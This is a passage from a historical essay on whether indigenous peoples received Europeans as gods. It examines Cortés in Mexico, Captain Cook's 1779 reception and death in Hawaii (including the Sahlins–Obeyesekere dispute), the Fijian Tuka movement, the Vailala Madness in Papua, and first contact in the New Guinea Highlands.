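Her reading explains the costumes better than Townsend's does and the sorcerers just as well, since an embodied god is a human being with a human body. It also fits Townsend's remark that the allies might have meant Heredia and men like him as possible victims. But its sources are weak. The costumes come from the fabulous half of Book Twelve, and the Codex Mexicanus, the only manuscript that pictures both Moctezuma's gifts and those of Cortés, dates from between 1571 and 1590, when the legend was already well established. Inga Clendinnen's work on the siege is also evidence against any lasting wish to sacrifice Spaniards as gods. She finds that the warriors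 mostly killed them with a blow to the back of the head, as they killed criminals, and used sacrifice chiefly to frighten the Spaniards who were watching.

Both sides of this dispute cite the Nahua historian Chimalpahin. Bassett cites a note Chimalpahin added to Gómara's book, which repeats and expands on the claim that the Spaniards were divine. Townsend cites the annals Chimalpahin wrote for Nahua readers, in which the Spaniards are foreign invaders whose arrival is recorded as part of the ordinary sequence of years. Townsend's *Fifth Sun* (2019), a history of the Aztecs, makes such Nahuatl annals central and maintains her position on the white gods.

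### The four questions in Mexico

Many Nahuas classed the Spaniards as *teotl* for a while, a category that included gods and spirits but also impersonators and dangerous powers. Some may have thought the Spaniards more than human in the first days. There is no contemporary evidence that anyone identified Cortés with Quetzalcoatl in 1519.

The only evidence of worship is the offerings of blood and the flat statement in chapter 8, and Moctezuma's conduct elsewhere does not look like worship. He sent sorcerers and bribes, and he had a nobleman pose as him on the road. In Lockhart's chapter 12, the Tlaxcalans and Cempoalans expose the impostor. Worship of the Spaniards should have grown after the conquest, but Motolinía complained that for five years nobody paid the friars any attention. When Cortés ordered the nobles to send their sons to the friars' school, many sent servants instead, trusting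 the Spaniards not to notice. In a written version of talks from 1524, Nahua priests tell the Franciscans that they have lost their power and their kingdom but would rather die than give up their gods.

Book Twelve contains little about a sacred origin for the newcomers' wealth. When the stewards bring back glass beads from Grijalva's ships, Moctezuma treats them as jewels, taking them for fine turquoise and threatening the custodians with the loss of their homes and children if one goes missing. Iron appears throughout, in swords, helmets, lances and bows, and the book presents it as the reason men died.

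The most revealing evidence on whether anyone obeyed out of reverence comes from the people of Teocalhueyacan, a town outside the capital. In Lockhart's chapter 26, they arrange to address "the Captain, the god" and call themselves his subjects, but they want to talk to him about Moctezuma's tribute, which has exhausted them.

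## Captain Cook in Hawaii, 1779, and the dispute over whether he was received as a god

The accounts of Captain James Cook's reception in Hawaii were written much closer to the event than the story that Cortés was the returning Quetzalcoatl, which grew up after the conquest. Cortés himself never wrote that anyone worshipped him. In January 1779 British officers watched priests anoint Cook, try to feed him and chant the name of the god Lono, and described it in their journals. Four weeks later Hawaiians killed him. Since the 1980s anthropologists have argued, often bitterly, about whether the priests took him for a god and what they understood a god to be.

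### From the landing to the killing

Cook was on his third Pacific voyage, with two ships, the *Resolution* and the *Discovery*, when he stopped at Kauai, at the western end of the Hawaiian chain, in January 1778. He returned to the islands on November 26, reaching Maui, where Kalaniopu'u, the ruler of the island of Hawaii, was fighting a war. The ships then spent more than six weeks sailing around Hawaii itself, trading offshore, before they anchored in Kealakekua Bay on January 17, 1779. The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins (1989), in *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, puts the crowd that met them at 10,000, probably five times the number who normally lived there. The crowd sang, clapped and jumped up and down, and the sailors who tried to count the canoes found at least 500.

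That day Koah, a priest, came aboard, wrapped Cook in red cloth, gave him a small pig and recited at length. Lieutenant James King noticed that Hawaiians dressed their images in the same cloth and offered them the same kind of pig. On shore, men with wands walked ahead of Cook calling out "Lono", and people lay face down or ran away. At the temple of Hikiau, Koah held out to Cook a hog that had been rotting on the offering stage. Then Koah and King each held up one of Cook's arms while a procession brought baked pork, breadfruit and coconuts, and the crowd answered the priest's chant with Lono's name. The priest rubbed Cook's face, hands and shoulders with chewed coconut. When it was time to eat, Cook could not swallow anything because he remembered that Koah had handled the rotting hog. Koah chewed the food for him as a courtesy, but Cook still could not eat it.

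Priests repeated these ceremonies over the next days, and ordinary people kept prostrating themselves. John Ledyard, one of the expedition's chroniclers, thought Cook made a joke of it. According to Macmillan's *The Loneliness of a God*, Ledyard described him walking past people on the ground, waiting until they got up to stare after him, then spinning around so that they had to drop again. Sahlins warns that Ledyard is not the most reliable witness.

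Kalaniopu'u came over from Maui on January 25 (January 24 in a Hawaiian account that the Bishop Museum published in translation). He gave Cook feather garments and, according to that account, worshipped Lono. Within days he and his chiefs were asking when the ships would leave, and King thought they looked pleased to hear that it would be soon. The ships left on February 4 but returned to the bay on February 11 because a mast was failing.

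This time fewer people came to meet them. In the Hawaiian account, the sailors' relations with local women, some of whom had become fond of them, turned the men against Lono and his crew. On February 13 some Hawaiians took iron from a ship. According to the historian Samuel Kamakau's 1867 account in a Hawaiian newspaper, translated in nupepa's *The meeting of Kalaniopuu and Cook, 1867* (2016), the British opened fire and seized a canoe belonging to Palea, a favorite of the king, and one of them knocked Palea down. Palea's men attacked the British, but Palea got up and ended the fight. His men stopped because they feared that Lono would kill them.

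Somebody then stole a ship's boat. On the morning of February 14 Cook went ashore to take Kalaniopu'u hostage until the boat was returned, and a crowd killed Cook on the beach. The chiefs divided his bones among themselves. Soon afterwards two priests of Lono defied the chiefs and smuggled a piece of the body out to the *Resolution*. One of the priests wept. They asked King when Lono would return. Others later asked him the same question, and also what Lono would do to them when he came. William Bligh, who was also on the voyage and hated King, said King had made this up, but two other men on the ships recorded the same belief.

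### Lono and the Makahiki

Lono was one of the great Polynesian gods, associated with rain, fertility and healing. His opposite was Ku, the patron of war and politics, to whom Hawaiian kings offered human sacrifices. During the Makahiki, a season of about four months around the turn of the year, the usual royal rites for Ku stopped and Lono took precedence.

At the height of the season attendants carried Lono's image clockwise around the island for 23 days. It was a pole about sixteen feet long with a crosspiece, hung with white cloth, ferns and feathers. Each district brought tribute, and people feasted, danced and boxed, while war and going to sea in canoes were forbidden. In a rite called *hanaipu*, held when the image reached a chief's house, somebody rubbed it with chewed coconut, and the chief hand-fed its carrier because the carrier was the god's mouth. After the circuit the king came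 in from the sea and had to parry spears that men threw at him. He then entered the temple as the victor, and Lono's image was taken apart until the next year. A few more ceremonies allowed the king to eat pork again and return to his ordinary religious duties.

Three Danish anthropologists argued in 1988 that no such festival existed in Cook's day and that Hawaiian writers trained at a mission school had put it together in the 1830s. Sahlins easily answered them with evidence recorded before the first missionaries landed in 1820. A British trader, James Colnett, had sketched the crosspiece image in his journal in January 1788, and visitors in the 1790s and 1800s described the spear-throwing, the tribute and the ban on war.

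### Sahlins's argument

In books published in 1981 and 1985, Sahlins argued that Hawaiians received Cook as the god Lono, as part of a larger theory about how a culture absorbs an event and is changed by it. He starts with the timing of Cook's visits, which fell in two successive Makahiki seasons, first at Kauai and then at Maui. On November 30, 1778, a man in a red feather cloak paddled out to the *Discovery* and asked for "our Arrona", so the king's party probably knew Cook as Lono before he set foot on their island, Hawaii. His ships then sailed clockwise around the island, as the god did, and stopped at the bay where Lono had a temple and a group of priests.

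Sahlins printed King's journal account of the rites at Hikiau beside two Hawaiian descriptions of the *hanaipu*. The three accounts agree on the chanted responses, the food, the kava, the coconut and the feeding. Cook's arms were held out, which gave him the shape of the image of Lono. Neither Hawaiian writer was describing Cook, so the match is hard to attribute to a legend about him.

Cook left on February 4, just after the last ceremonies of the season, so in Sahlins's account Lono left on schedule. Cook came back a week later, after the king had resumed his rule. Christopher Pinney, summarizing the theory in Times Higher Education, describes him as out of phase with the ritual cycle. In the festival, the king defeats Lono in a mock battle and takes over the god's powers for human use. In Sahlins's account, Cook was now a Lono who should have been gone, ashore with armed men and trying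 to lead the king away. Sahlins did not think anyone planned the killing, but he denied that it was quite an accident. He called it "the historical metaphor of a mythical reality", because the Hawaiians did in earnest what they acted out each year.

The calendar is weaker evidence than it looks. The Hawaiian months followed the moon, and the god's circuit could have run either from November 14 to December 6 or from December 14 to January 4. Sahlins preferred the later dates largely because they fit what happened around the ships, so he cannot count all of that fit as evidence. Some of it is still impressive. About fifteen men on the two ships kept notes on the trade, and none of them recorded buying fish between November 26 and January 4, although canoes brought out plenty of pigs and fruit, as one would expect if fishing was banned. But Cook's route took him far out to sea for days at a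 time, and even on the later dates the god had finished his journey two weeks before the priests fed Cook at Hikiau. Sahlins never said that Cook's circuit matched the god's exactly, and he allowed that the priests may have improvised.

### Obeyesekere's objections

In 1992 Gananath Obeyesekere, a Princeton anthropologist from Sri Lanka, answered with *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook*. He wrote that he knew of nobody in his own country, which Europeans had also colonized, who had taken them for gods. In a sympathetic review, *On the Practical, Pragmatic, and Political Interpretations of a Death*, David Hanlon read the book as the story of two deaths, Cook's and that of Obeyesekere's friend Wijedasa, a Sri Lankan cabdriver killed by political forces because he would not betray his son.

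Obeyesekere's main argument is that Hawaiians had as much practical rationality as Europeans, by which he means the ability to think through a problem and judge it by practical criteria. In his view, they could see that the strangers were hungry, that they died, and that Cook didn't look Hawaiian and could barely talk to them. People who sailed between islands would also have understood that a ship with a broken mast has to come back, so Cook's return would not have caused a religious crisis.

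Obeyesekere thought the ceremony King saw at Hikiau was the installation of a chief. Chiefs bore the name Lono, and in his view Kalaniopu'u, who had failed to conquer Maui, wanted Cook to feel obliged to help him with his guns. He thought Hawaiians might have deified Cook after his death, as they did some of their own chiefs, but had not received him as a god when he arrived.

Gananath Obeyesekere argued that the story of Hawaiians taking Cook for a god was European. "I doubt that the natives created their European god", he wrote, and he traced the idea back through explorers who made the same report wherever they landed. He later cited Francis Drake, who was sure that the Miwok of California took his men for gods even though, much like Columbus in the Caribbean, he knew none of the local language. American missionaries then taught the story to their Hawaiian pupils, so Hawaiian histories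 written under their guidance could not count as independent confirmation.

The book won two prizes and mostly favorable reviews. It rightly argued that the published version of a voyage can differ from the shipboard journal, and that an officer who knew little Hawaiian could mistake respect for worship. Even the anthropologist Valerio Valeri (1994), who disagreed with most of it, valued its history of how the British Empire, settlers and missionaries had used the legend.

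### Sahlins's reply

Sahlins's answer, *How "Natives" Think* (1995), went through Obeyesekere's claims almost line by line. Some of the important evidence predates the missionaries. Hawaiians asked about Lono's return in the weeks after Cook was killed. When Colnett came back in 1791, they asked him whether Cook would come again and how long he would stay angry with them, and they blamed Cook for two volcanic eruptions. Sahlins had also pointed out in 1989 that American missionaries had no reason to invent a British god, because they and the British residents were rivals. The chiefs who ruled in the 1820s had abolished the old religion themselves.

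Sahlins also objected to Obeyesekere's use of the word "rational", accusing him of defending the Hawaiians by turning them into Europeans with common sense. In Hawaiian thought the sweet potato was a body of Lono, and so was the pig. A Hawaiian who said this could still see a sweet potato, just as a Catholic who says that the bread is the body of Christ can still see bread. Such claims are about what a thing is and what it belongs with, so watching Cook eat would not have refuted the claim that he was Lono. Valeri adds that Hawaiian gods were always hungry, and carvers often gave them huge gaping mouths.

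Obeyesekere answered that people may share ways of thinking even when they hold different ideas, and he complained, with some justification, about the abuse in Sahlins's book. His better point was that Sahlins and Valeri wrote with great confidence of "the classical rules" of Hawaiian ritual, although writers had recorded those rules decades after Cook's visit.

### What the evidence can bear

In *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins* (1997), the anthropologist Robert Borofsky reexamined the documents and the reviews and found many errors in Obeyesekere's book. For example, the book describes Cook going "round and round" the island, but the ships went around once. Few of the 29 reviewers Borofsky read had noticed the book's contradictions, and he suspected that most had accepted its references without checking them because the argument suited the times.

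Sahlins's most damaging objection is to Obeyesekere's claim that Cook's deification was a European myth. If the British habitually imagined that islanders worshipped them, they should have reported it all over the Pacific, yet both scholars accept that they reported it about Cook nowhere else in Polynesia. Obeyesekere replied that people fell on their faces in front of Cook and called him Lono only in Hawaii. But people at Kauai had already prostrated themselves to him in 1778, and nobody on the ships wrote then that they took him for a god, so the British must have seen something more than prostration at Kealakekua.

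The theory that Hawaiians installed Cook as a chief also has little support. Valeri, who knew the ritual texts well, found no rite for giving an adult stranger rank, except in a legend about a commoner who went through birth and circumcision again. Rulers installed themselves by sacrificing in the main temple. There is also no evidence that Kalaniopu'u asked for help against Maui, a request that several officers would surely have written down. The idea isn't absurd, though. Herb Kawainui Kane, a Hawaiian artist and scholar who replied to Borofsky in the same journal, noted that a joint war was the proposal Pacific chiefs most often made to European captains, and he called the hospitality at Kealakekua "the classic set-up".

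Valeri did not think the evidence fully supported Sahlins either. He divided the ceremony at Hikiau into two parts. The first, before the image of Ku, resembled a king's sacrifice, and only the second was the feeding of Lono. No recorded rite combines the two, so the priests probably invented the ceremony for the occasion, perhaps to steer a dangerous visitor towards his peaceful side. Cook was also usually wrapped in red, whereas Lono's image wore white.

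Obeyesekere argues that Hawaiians saw Cook as a chief named Lono, while Sahlins argues that they saw him as one of the god Lono's many bodies. Borofsky thinks the two views are quite close if Hawaiian chiefs could themselves be divine, as Obeyesekere partly conceded. The Hawaiians of 1779 disagreed about Cook more sharply than the two scholars do. The priests of Lono fed the British without asking for payment, announced Cook as Lono wherever he went, and stayed loyal after his death. The warrior chiefs, according to the official account of the voyage, looked after their own interests. Chiefs did not prostrate themselves before Cook, and by February 13 his status was open to argument.

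Most of the specialists and reviewers cited here lean towards Sahlins's view that Hawaiians received Cook as a god. The philosopher Ian Hacking, in *Aloha, aloha*, began on Obeyesekere's side but ended by thinking the balance of probability was against it. Nicholas Thomas (1994), in *Commonsense Sorcery*, found Obeyesekere's book full of potential but underresearched in places. Pinney judged Sahlins persuasive but thought a final victory impossible. That seems fair if the claim is only that in January 1779 the priests of Lono, and many ordinary people, treated Cook as a form of Lono. Sahlins's use of the ritual calendar to explain the killing is much less secure, because a stolen boat, an attempted kidnapping and three days of bad feeling would be enough to account for it.

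### Hawaiian accounts and the word *akua*

Two professors from the mainland argued for years over what Hawaiians had thought of Cook, but Hawaiians were seldom asked. Happy Dancing's *They Debated Hawaiian Beliefs, But Didn't Listen to Native Hawaiians* (2025) interviews Umi Perkins, a political scientist in Honolulu, who says people there found the debate a little silly for that reason. He thinks Obeyesekere was too quick to treat Hawaiian historians such as Kamakau as mouthpieces for the missionaries. The scholar Noenoe Silva has shown that Kamakau's English translators cut much of his text, including his context for *akua*, a word that could mean a spirit or a living person of immense power. Silva argues that Cook may or may not have seemed to be an *akua*, but that being one had little to do with what English speakers of the time meant by "god". In Kamakau's own account, Cook's visit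 is one episode in the politics of the islands, and not the most important one.

Kane makes the same point using the name Lono. A man at Kealakekua whom the British called Omeeah also had the title Lono, and commoners prostrated themselves to him too. Hawaiians told King that Lono was both an invisible being in the heavens and a title belonging to a man of high rank. Kane compares this to Catholics who regard the pope as in some way a manifestation of Christ but never confuse the two. He also doubts that anyone was waiting for Lono. In the full legend, a king named Lono sails away mad with grief, then recovers and comes home, generations before Cook. That weakens the popular story that Cook fulfilled a prophecy, but it doesn't explain why the priests asked when he would return.

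Another supposed proof that Cook was received as Lono is Queen Lili'uokalani's statement that priests performed the Kumulipo, the Hawaiian creation chant, for him. The Hawaiian scholar ku'ualoha ho'omanawanui, in *Rethinking Lono, Cook, and the Kumulipo*, finds no direct connection between Lono and the chant. Valeri had already observed that none of the chanting at Hikiau lasted long enough to include the whole Kumulipo.

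Perkins describes people who suspected that Cook was Lono and tested him. One test was whether he would sleep with low-ranking women, which a high chief would not do because it polluted his line. Another was whether he kept his dignity in a fight. He failed both. These tests come from Hawaiian tradition and can't be confirmed from British journals, but they fit a story that visitors heard at Kealakekua in the 1820s, in which the man who first stabbed Cook wanted to see if Cook would bleed.

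### Who honored Cook, and who obeyed him

The Hawaiian case fits the popular claim much better than the Mexican case does on the first two of the four questions. Many Hawaiians considered Cook an *akua*, a word with a wide meaning, and priests gave him rites that belonged to a god's image. Some of what the British called adoration was ordinary deference to rank, but the feeding at Hikiau went beyond that.

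There is little sign that Hawaiians saw Cook's goods as sacred. Kamakau reports that people called the ship Lono's temple, but they prized its iron for making daggers and took iron when they could.

The honors Cook received did not make him safe or his wishes binding. If Kamakau's 1867 account is right, Palea's men broke off their fight for fear of Lono, as they called Cook. The next morning, 28 days after the ceremony at Hikiau, a crowd killed Cook when he tried to take their king. Valeri sees no contradiction between the killing and a belief that Cook was a god, because Polynesians mocked their gods, and sometimes destroyed the images of gods who had let them down in war, without doubting that they were gods.

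Cook's cult grew after his death. By the 1790s Kamehameha, who had seized the kingdom from Kalaniopu'u's heir, had what people said were Cook's bones. Later reports describe priests carrying them around the island every year in a basket covered with red feathers and collecting offerings for Lono, which supported Hawaiian priests. Kamehameha also courted the British, flew their flag and called King George his brother, and the memory of Cook probably helped. But reverence wasn't enough to make him break a religious rule for a British captain. In January 1794 George Vancouver asked him to leave the district where he was celebrating the Makahiki. The rites forbade him to leave, but he agreed when Vancouver threatened to take his trade to Kamehameha's great enemy on Maui.

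## First contacts and early prophets in Fiji and New Guinea, 1870s to 1930s

A century after Hawaiian priests fed Cook in 1779 to honor him as a visitor, a Fijian priest named Navosavakadua told his followers that the British had deceived them about their own gods, who would soon return and end British rule. Prophets like him hardly figure in the stories of Cortés and Cook, but in Melanesia they often explained the newcomers to everyone else. The early prophets spoke to people who already knew missionaries, officials and plantation work. But in the mountains of New Guinea, about a million people had no contact with Europeans until the 1930s, and some of them lived long enough to describe the first meetings on film.

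### The Tuka movement in Fiji

Thirteen Fijian chiefs ceded the islands to Queen Victoria in 1874, after about forty years of Wesleyan missionary work. In 1885 the Colonial Secretary reported to London that men dressed as warriors were marching and drilling in the mountains of Viti Levu, the largest island. They were followers of Navosavakadua, a hereditary priest who promised them *tuka*, or immortality. The movement had its own water of immortality, which recalled both baptism and the ritual drinking of kava, a mildly psychoactive drink made from a root.

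Kaplan (1989), in *The "Dangerous and Disaffected Native" in Fiji*, quotes the colonial officer Carew on the teachings of the priest Navosavakadua. Two sons of the Fijian ancestor god Degei had vanished in a great flood, and Navosavakadua announced that they were about to return. The world would turn over, and Christianity and the colonial government would go. He thought the Bible agreed with Fijian belief, but he said that someone had replaced the names of Degei's sons with Jehovah and Jesus. In another version of the prophecy, the whites would serve the Fijians, and chiefs and commoners would change places. His charge that scripture had been stolen resembled the later Melanesian belief in stolen cargo.

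The British had already deported him once and let him come home. In 1887 they passed an ordinance that let them confine "Disaffected or Dangerous Natives" to particular places, and used it to exile him to the remote island of Rotuma, where he died ten years later. When the movement revived in 1891, Governor John Thurston toured the interior, lectured the priest's relatives and had them deported too. They could not return to rebuild their village until 1909, and officials kept looking for signs of *tuka* into the 1930s.

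Scholars later made Tuka a standard example of the cargo cult, a label Kaplan (1995) rejects in *Neither Cargo nor Cult*. She starts from a division in Fijian society between chiefs and "people of the land". Chiefs ruled, but the people of the land installed them, fought for them and supplied the oracle priests who spoke for the gods, so a chief depended on their consent. Sir Arthur Gordon, the first British governor, thought Fiji resembled the Scottish Highlands of three or four centuries earlier, and he set out to rule it through its chiefs. He thought Fijian custom consisted of Christianity and chiefly rank, and his system had no place for the priests of the land people. When one of those priests gathered men and claimed authority, officials could see it only as superstition or rebellion, and later as a "cult". On this reading, Navosavakadua was such a priest asserting an old right in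 new circumstances, and the idea that he led a cult began with the British.

Kaplan doesn't present him as a harmless traditionalist, and she accepts that he and his followers may have been planning a war. Her case is stronger against the word "cargo" than against the word "cult". The prophecy in Carew's summary contains gods, soldiers and female attendants, but no manufactured goods. However, a priest who promised immortality and announced that the world was about to turn over was leading a millenarian movement by almost any definition. Her main objection is that calling the movement a contagious superstition let officials avoid answering it as a rival claim to govern.

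Carew's summary describes the British as frauds with a government and never as gods or spirits. Fijians also had some experience with powerful foreigners by then. *Oceanic Encounters*, a collection of essays on early meetings in the Pacific, notes that Tongan traders and chiefs had settled in eastern Fiji and changed how its chiefs ranked, and suggests that such dealings may have shaped how islanders received Europeans.

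### The Vailala Madness

On September 10, 1919, a visitor reported to a government station in Papua, the Australian territory on the southern side of New Guinea, that villagers along the Gulf coast were twitching, shaking, moaning and uttering a mixture of Pidgin English and syllables that nobody could understand. The behavior spread along the coast and some miles up the Vailala river. Papuans called it "Head-he-go-round" and "Belly-don't-know", among other names, but it became known as the Vailala Madness.

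Almost everything known about the Vailala Madness comes from Francis Edgar Williams, a government anthropologist who arrived in 1922 and published a book about it the next year. Kohn's *A Text in Its Context* reexamines his account. Williams believed that the movement began with Evara, a man from the village of Iori on the lower Vailala. He interviewed Evara, who was proud of the distinction. G. H. Murray, the acting magistrate whose reports cover the first months, named a different man, Kori. People told Williams that the movement had spread by supernatural means, but he thought that visitors saw the shaking in one village and took it home, and that some leaders travelled to make converts, occasionally by force.

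The shaking men were supposed to be speaking "Djaman", or German, which rose from the stomach and did not have to be learned. Peter Worsley later suggested that Papuans had heard about German at Rabaul, which belonged to Germany until 1914, and favored it as the language of the government's enemies. In December 1922 Williams watched a young man named Karoa lose his temper because several visitors had entered a building without consulting him. Karoa poured out this language, stuttering, heaving and gesturing in front of his stomach as if to help the words up, and then stamped round the flagpole shouting phrases such as "Come on boy!" Williams noticed that the Pidgin in these outbursts sounded like plantation talk. He sorted the shakers into those who could not help shaking, those who were pretending, and those who brought it on deliberately and then gave way to it.

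The beliefs lasted longer than the shaking. Villagers expected a steamer to bring their dead relatives, along with tobacco, calico, axes, knives and food. They believed the dead would be white, and often mistook living white men for them. They laid out elaborate feasts for the dead and put up flagpoles and houses they called "offices", through which they believed the ancestors could send them messages. According to Lindstrom, they also drilled, and sat at tables decorated with flowers in imitation of Australians at tea. Evara said that "brown skins were no good", which Williams took as Evara's contempt for his own race.

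In the movement's early days, some people also expected the steamer to bring rifles, which they could use to drive the whites out of Papua. That hope is hard to read as reverence for Australians, even though villagers sometimes took a white man for a dead relative. The two beliefs would be consistent if villagers thought their ancestors were the rightful owners of whiteness, ships and tinned food, and the Australians merely happened to have them. This is an interpretation, and Williams did not record anyone putting it that way.

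Williams was most distressed that the villagers had given up their old ceremonies, including male initiation, and destroyed the ritual objects that went with them. When he asked why, most people answered that the "Head-he-go-round Men" had told them to, and they had obeyed without question. Others mentioned the missionaries, or said that there was too much work to do for the white man. The first answer is some of the clearest evidence of religious obedience in these cases, because people obeyed neighbors who shook, even when it meant giving up customs that had governed their lives.

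The village of Orokolo resisted the movement, while Arihave, a mile away, was what Williams called a "hot bed" of it. The two villages must have met much the same patrols, missionaries and labor recruiters, so the difference had a more local cause than contact with Europeans. It might have been a family quarrel or one stubborn elder, but Williams did not try to find out.

### What Williams was employed to see

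Kohn explains much of the book by Williams's job. Hubert Murray, the lieutenant-governor of Papua, thought Papuans incapable of running their own affairs, and he needed an anthropologist to judge their customs and advise him when to interfere. A tax on Papuans that he introduced in 1919, the year the movement began, helped pay for the post. Williams attributed the movement's origins mainly to Evara's personality. He did not ask how the colonial occupation, in which he took part, might have contributed to it, although his informants had complained to him about the work.

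Williams's training encouraged the same view. He was an Australian Rhodes scholar, fresh from Oxford, where he had learned functionalism, the theory that every custom helps hold a society together. He compared a society to a watch that stops if one wheel is removed. By this reasoning, losing their ceremonies put the Gulf villages in mortal danger, and he spent the second half of his book describing the lost rituals and pleading for their revival. He described the shaking as an illness, blamed it on the native temperament and mob psychology, and presented himself as the man who could cure it. He doubted that Christian doctrine could replace the old rites, since he considered Papuans too childlike to absorb it, and he later suggested cricket and football as substitutes. Murray politely disagreed about Christianity in his introduction to the book.

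By 1934 Williams had changed his mind about much of this. The societies of the Gulf had not collapsed, people had brought back some of the ceremonies by 1931, and the beliefs about the steamer were passing into legend. He now thought the movement's offerings had the marks of genuine ritual. Kohn wonders whether he would have been so generous if the movement had still been active. Glynn Cochrane, who worked with government records for a book published in 1970, wrote that the administration had broken the movement by jailing its leaders. Williams never mentioned this, and Kohn can't settle whether he concealed it, he didn't know, or Cochrane was wrong.

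Later theorists have used this one witness, Williams, to support quite different theories. Anthony Wallace saw a society under psychological stress building a more satisfying culture. Theodore Schwartz saw relative deprivation, the gap between what people have and what they think they are due, and thought the shakers were imitating illness rather than suffering from it. Worsley saw a protest against colonial rule. Williams had interviewed few individuals in any depth. The evidence for the flagpoles, speeches and abandoned ceremonies is reasonably secure, because Murray or Williams saw them or their remains, but nobody can now establish what the people who shook were thinking or feeling.

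### The Highlands, 1930 to 1935

Australia also governed northeastern New Guinea, which it had taken from Germany, under a League of Nations mandate to protect the inhabitants. Officials believed that its mountainous interior was almost empty. In 1930 the prospector Michael Leahy walked up from the coast to look for gold, and over the next few years he and his brothers found wide valleys full of gardens. The people there had been farming for some nine thousand years and did not know that anyone lived beyond the mountains. Gerigl Gande, a highlander quoted by Marcus Colchester in an article for the World Rainforest Movement, recalled that his people had thought "no one existed apart from ourselves and our enemies".

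Leahy took a movie camera with him. Half a century later the filmmakers Robin Anderson and Bob Connolly recovered his footage and retraced his route to interview people who remembered him. Their 1983 documentary sets the footage beside the memories of two surviving Leahy brothers and of the highlanders, according to Australian Screen's *First Contact*, a curator's guide to the film. Connolly used to tell friends that they had "the Aztecs on Cortez". The comparison is partly fair, because the highlanders spoke for themselves and no friar edited their accounts. But they were old people describing their youth, like the men whom Sahagún's assistants interviewed in the 1550s.

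Their testimony is strong on the first of the four questions. An old man in the film, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *The Reckoning*, said that people had believed their dead went to a distant place, turned white and came back as spirits, so they decided the strangers must be ancestors. In some areas people thought the dead lived in the east, the direction the Australians came from. Others thought the strangers were lightning come to earth, or sky beings who might be evil. Gopu Ataiamelahu, from a village near Goroka, remembered wondering whether these beings had come to kill everyone. People agreed not to touch them. In another recollection, the strangers smelled so odd that people thought the smell might be deadly and covered their noses with scented leaves.

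The popular claim gets some of its best support here. These people had never seen guns or steel, and some did conclude that the visitors were not ordinary human beings. But very few of their recollections involve anything like worship. The Smithsonian magazine article describes the highlanders as more curious than afraid, which is hard to reconcile with Gopu's memory, though the mood probably varied between valleys and from day to day. The highlanders soon began trading pigs, sweet potatoes and women for steel axes and seashells, which were common on the coast but precious in the mountains. Once word spread, communities tried to keep the strangers for themselves so that the wealth would not reach their enemies.

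Many highlanders also used trade to decide what the strangers were. The Australians handed over shells of a kind that highlanders already gave one another in the exchanges that bound groups together. *A Measure of Violence*, Bonnemère and Lemonnier's study of first contact among the Ankave of New Guinea, describes the effect, citing the anthropologists Marilyn Strathern and Chris Ballard. People had not been able to tell whether the Australians were human, and they took the shells as a sign that they were. Moctezuma's envoys may have been making a similar test when they offered the Spaniards blood. The Highland test is almost the reverse of what the popular claim would predict. The Australians had aircraft and a gramophone, but highlanders judged them by the familiar shells, which showed that the strangers knew how to behave.

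### The killings

The meetings were dangerous both when people thought the strangers were spirits and after they decided the strangers were human. Whenever Leahy reached a new group, he shot a pig to show what his rifle could do. If a leader tried to organize an attack, Leahy and his armed men from the coast shot a few people. Miners also lived off the land and had to buy food, so they could not simply leave when a village wanted nothing to do with them.

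In 1933 the miners and a colonial officer named Taylor were pushing through to Mount Hagen when a crowd gathered, shouting war cries and saying they would take everything the white men had. Some people snatched goods from the carriers. Taylor fired, and three men died. Ndika Nikints, who was there, remembered thinking that lightning was eating people up, and wishing he had never come. His account plainly shows awe at a weapon he could not explain, but that awe came after the robbery had begun, and it produced terror.

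In the film, Danny Leahy defended the killings. He said the brothers and all their carriers would otherwise have died, and that gold had nothing to do with it, though the brothers had gone there for gold. The man who remembered the white ancestors also described what came later. Every man had once been his own boss, he said, but "when they told us to work, we worked". By then he no longer explained such obedience by saying the white men were spirits.

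On a journey of more than five months in 1935, a government patrol went up the Strickland River and crossed the country of six peoples who had not met Europeans before. *Like People You See in a Dream* (1991), by Edward Schieffelin and Robert Crittenden, collects accounts of first contact from this journey. The title comes from an elder of the Etoro, the first of the six, describing what he thought when men in clothes walked out of the forest. The Etoro decided that the men were spirits coming openly, in daylight.

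The officers offered presents, as officers usually did, and this made things worse. According to the World Rainforest Movement, the Etoro believed that accepting a gift would put them under an obligation to the spirits. It would join two worlds that had to stay separate, and then everything might fall apart and everyone might die. The harder the strangers pressed their gifts, the more alarmed the Etoro became. In a confused encounter soon afterwards, the patrol shot one of them dead, and his people took this as confirmation that the strangers were spirits.

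Farther on, the patrol ignored taboo signs across the path and pressed beads on an old woman whose relatives were hiding in the forest. When the relatives went home, they found cloth, axes and machetes hanging from the rafters, and left everything where it was. When a visitor from another village asked why, they said they were afraid because the goods might come from the "Origin Time".

So these villagers did give the newcomers' wealth a sacred origin, the third of the four questions, and would not touch it for that reason. The usual cargo story assumes the opposite, that people will want goods more if they believe the goods come from the ancestors. By contrast, a Vailala villager in 1919 had known for years what calico and tobacco were for, and could want them from his ancestors with a fairly clear idea of what he would get.

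By the time it reached the Wola, the patrol was short of food. Fighting broke out in a narrow pass, and rifle and revolver fire killed or wounded more than fourteen people. The officers then sent their police to the nearest houses to get pigs. A Wola woman, Tensgay, remembered that the police butchered the pigs, came back, and fired into the house where the women and children were hiding, hitting six of them.

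### What it meant to be an ancestor

Peter Lawrence reports that villagers on New Guinea's north coast also took a newcomer, the Russian naturalist Nikolai Miklouho-Maclay, for a kind of god in the 1870s. *Oceanic Encounters* notes that scholars still argue over whether Pacific islanders saw Europeans as living humans, divine beings, demonic ancestral spirits, or all of these at once.

Calling newcomers spirits of the dead was a different kind of claim from calling them gods, though a European reader may take it for a slightly weaker version of the same one. A god in the Christian sense belongs to everybody, while an ancestor is somebody's father or aunt, with particular debts and grudges. *Cargó-hiedelmek és vallási élmények* (Leavitt 2006), an essay on cargo beliefs and religious experience published in Hungarian, draws on fieldwork Leavitt began in 1984 among the Bumbita Arapesh of northern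 New Guinea. It connects cargo beliefs with the hope that one's own immediate forebears would help. A villager who greeted an Australian as a returned relative might feel hope or fear and could reasonably expect a present, but would not have expected to build a temple.

The dead were not always welcome either. Twice a year, the Ankave drive the ghosts of the recently dead out of their valleys. Among people who do that, being taken for a dead man does not raise a stranger's status. Taking strangers for the dead could therefore lead people to prepare a feast at Vailala, hide in the forest in Etoro country, or reach for a bow. It gave them a first guess at who the strangers were and how risky it might be to deal with them, but it did not require them to obey the strangers.

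### The Ankave

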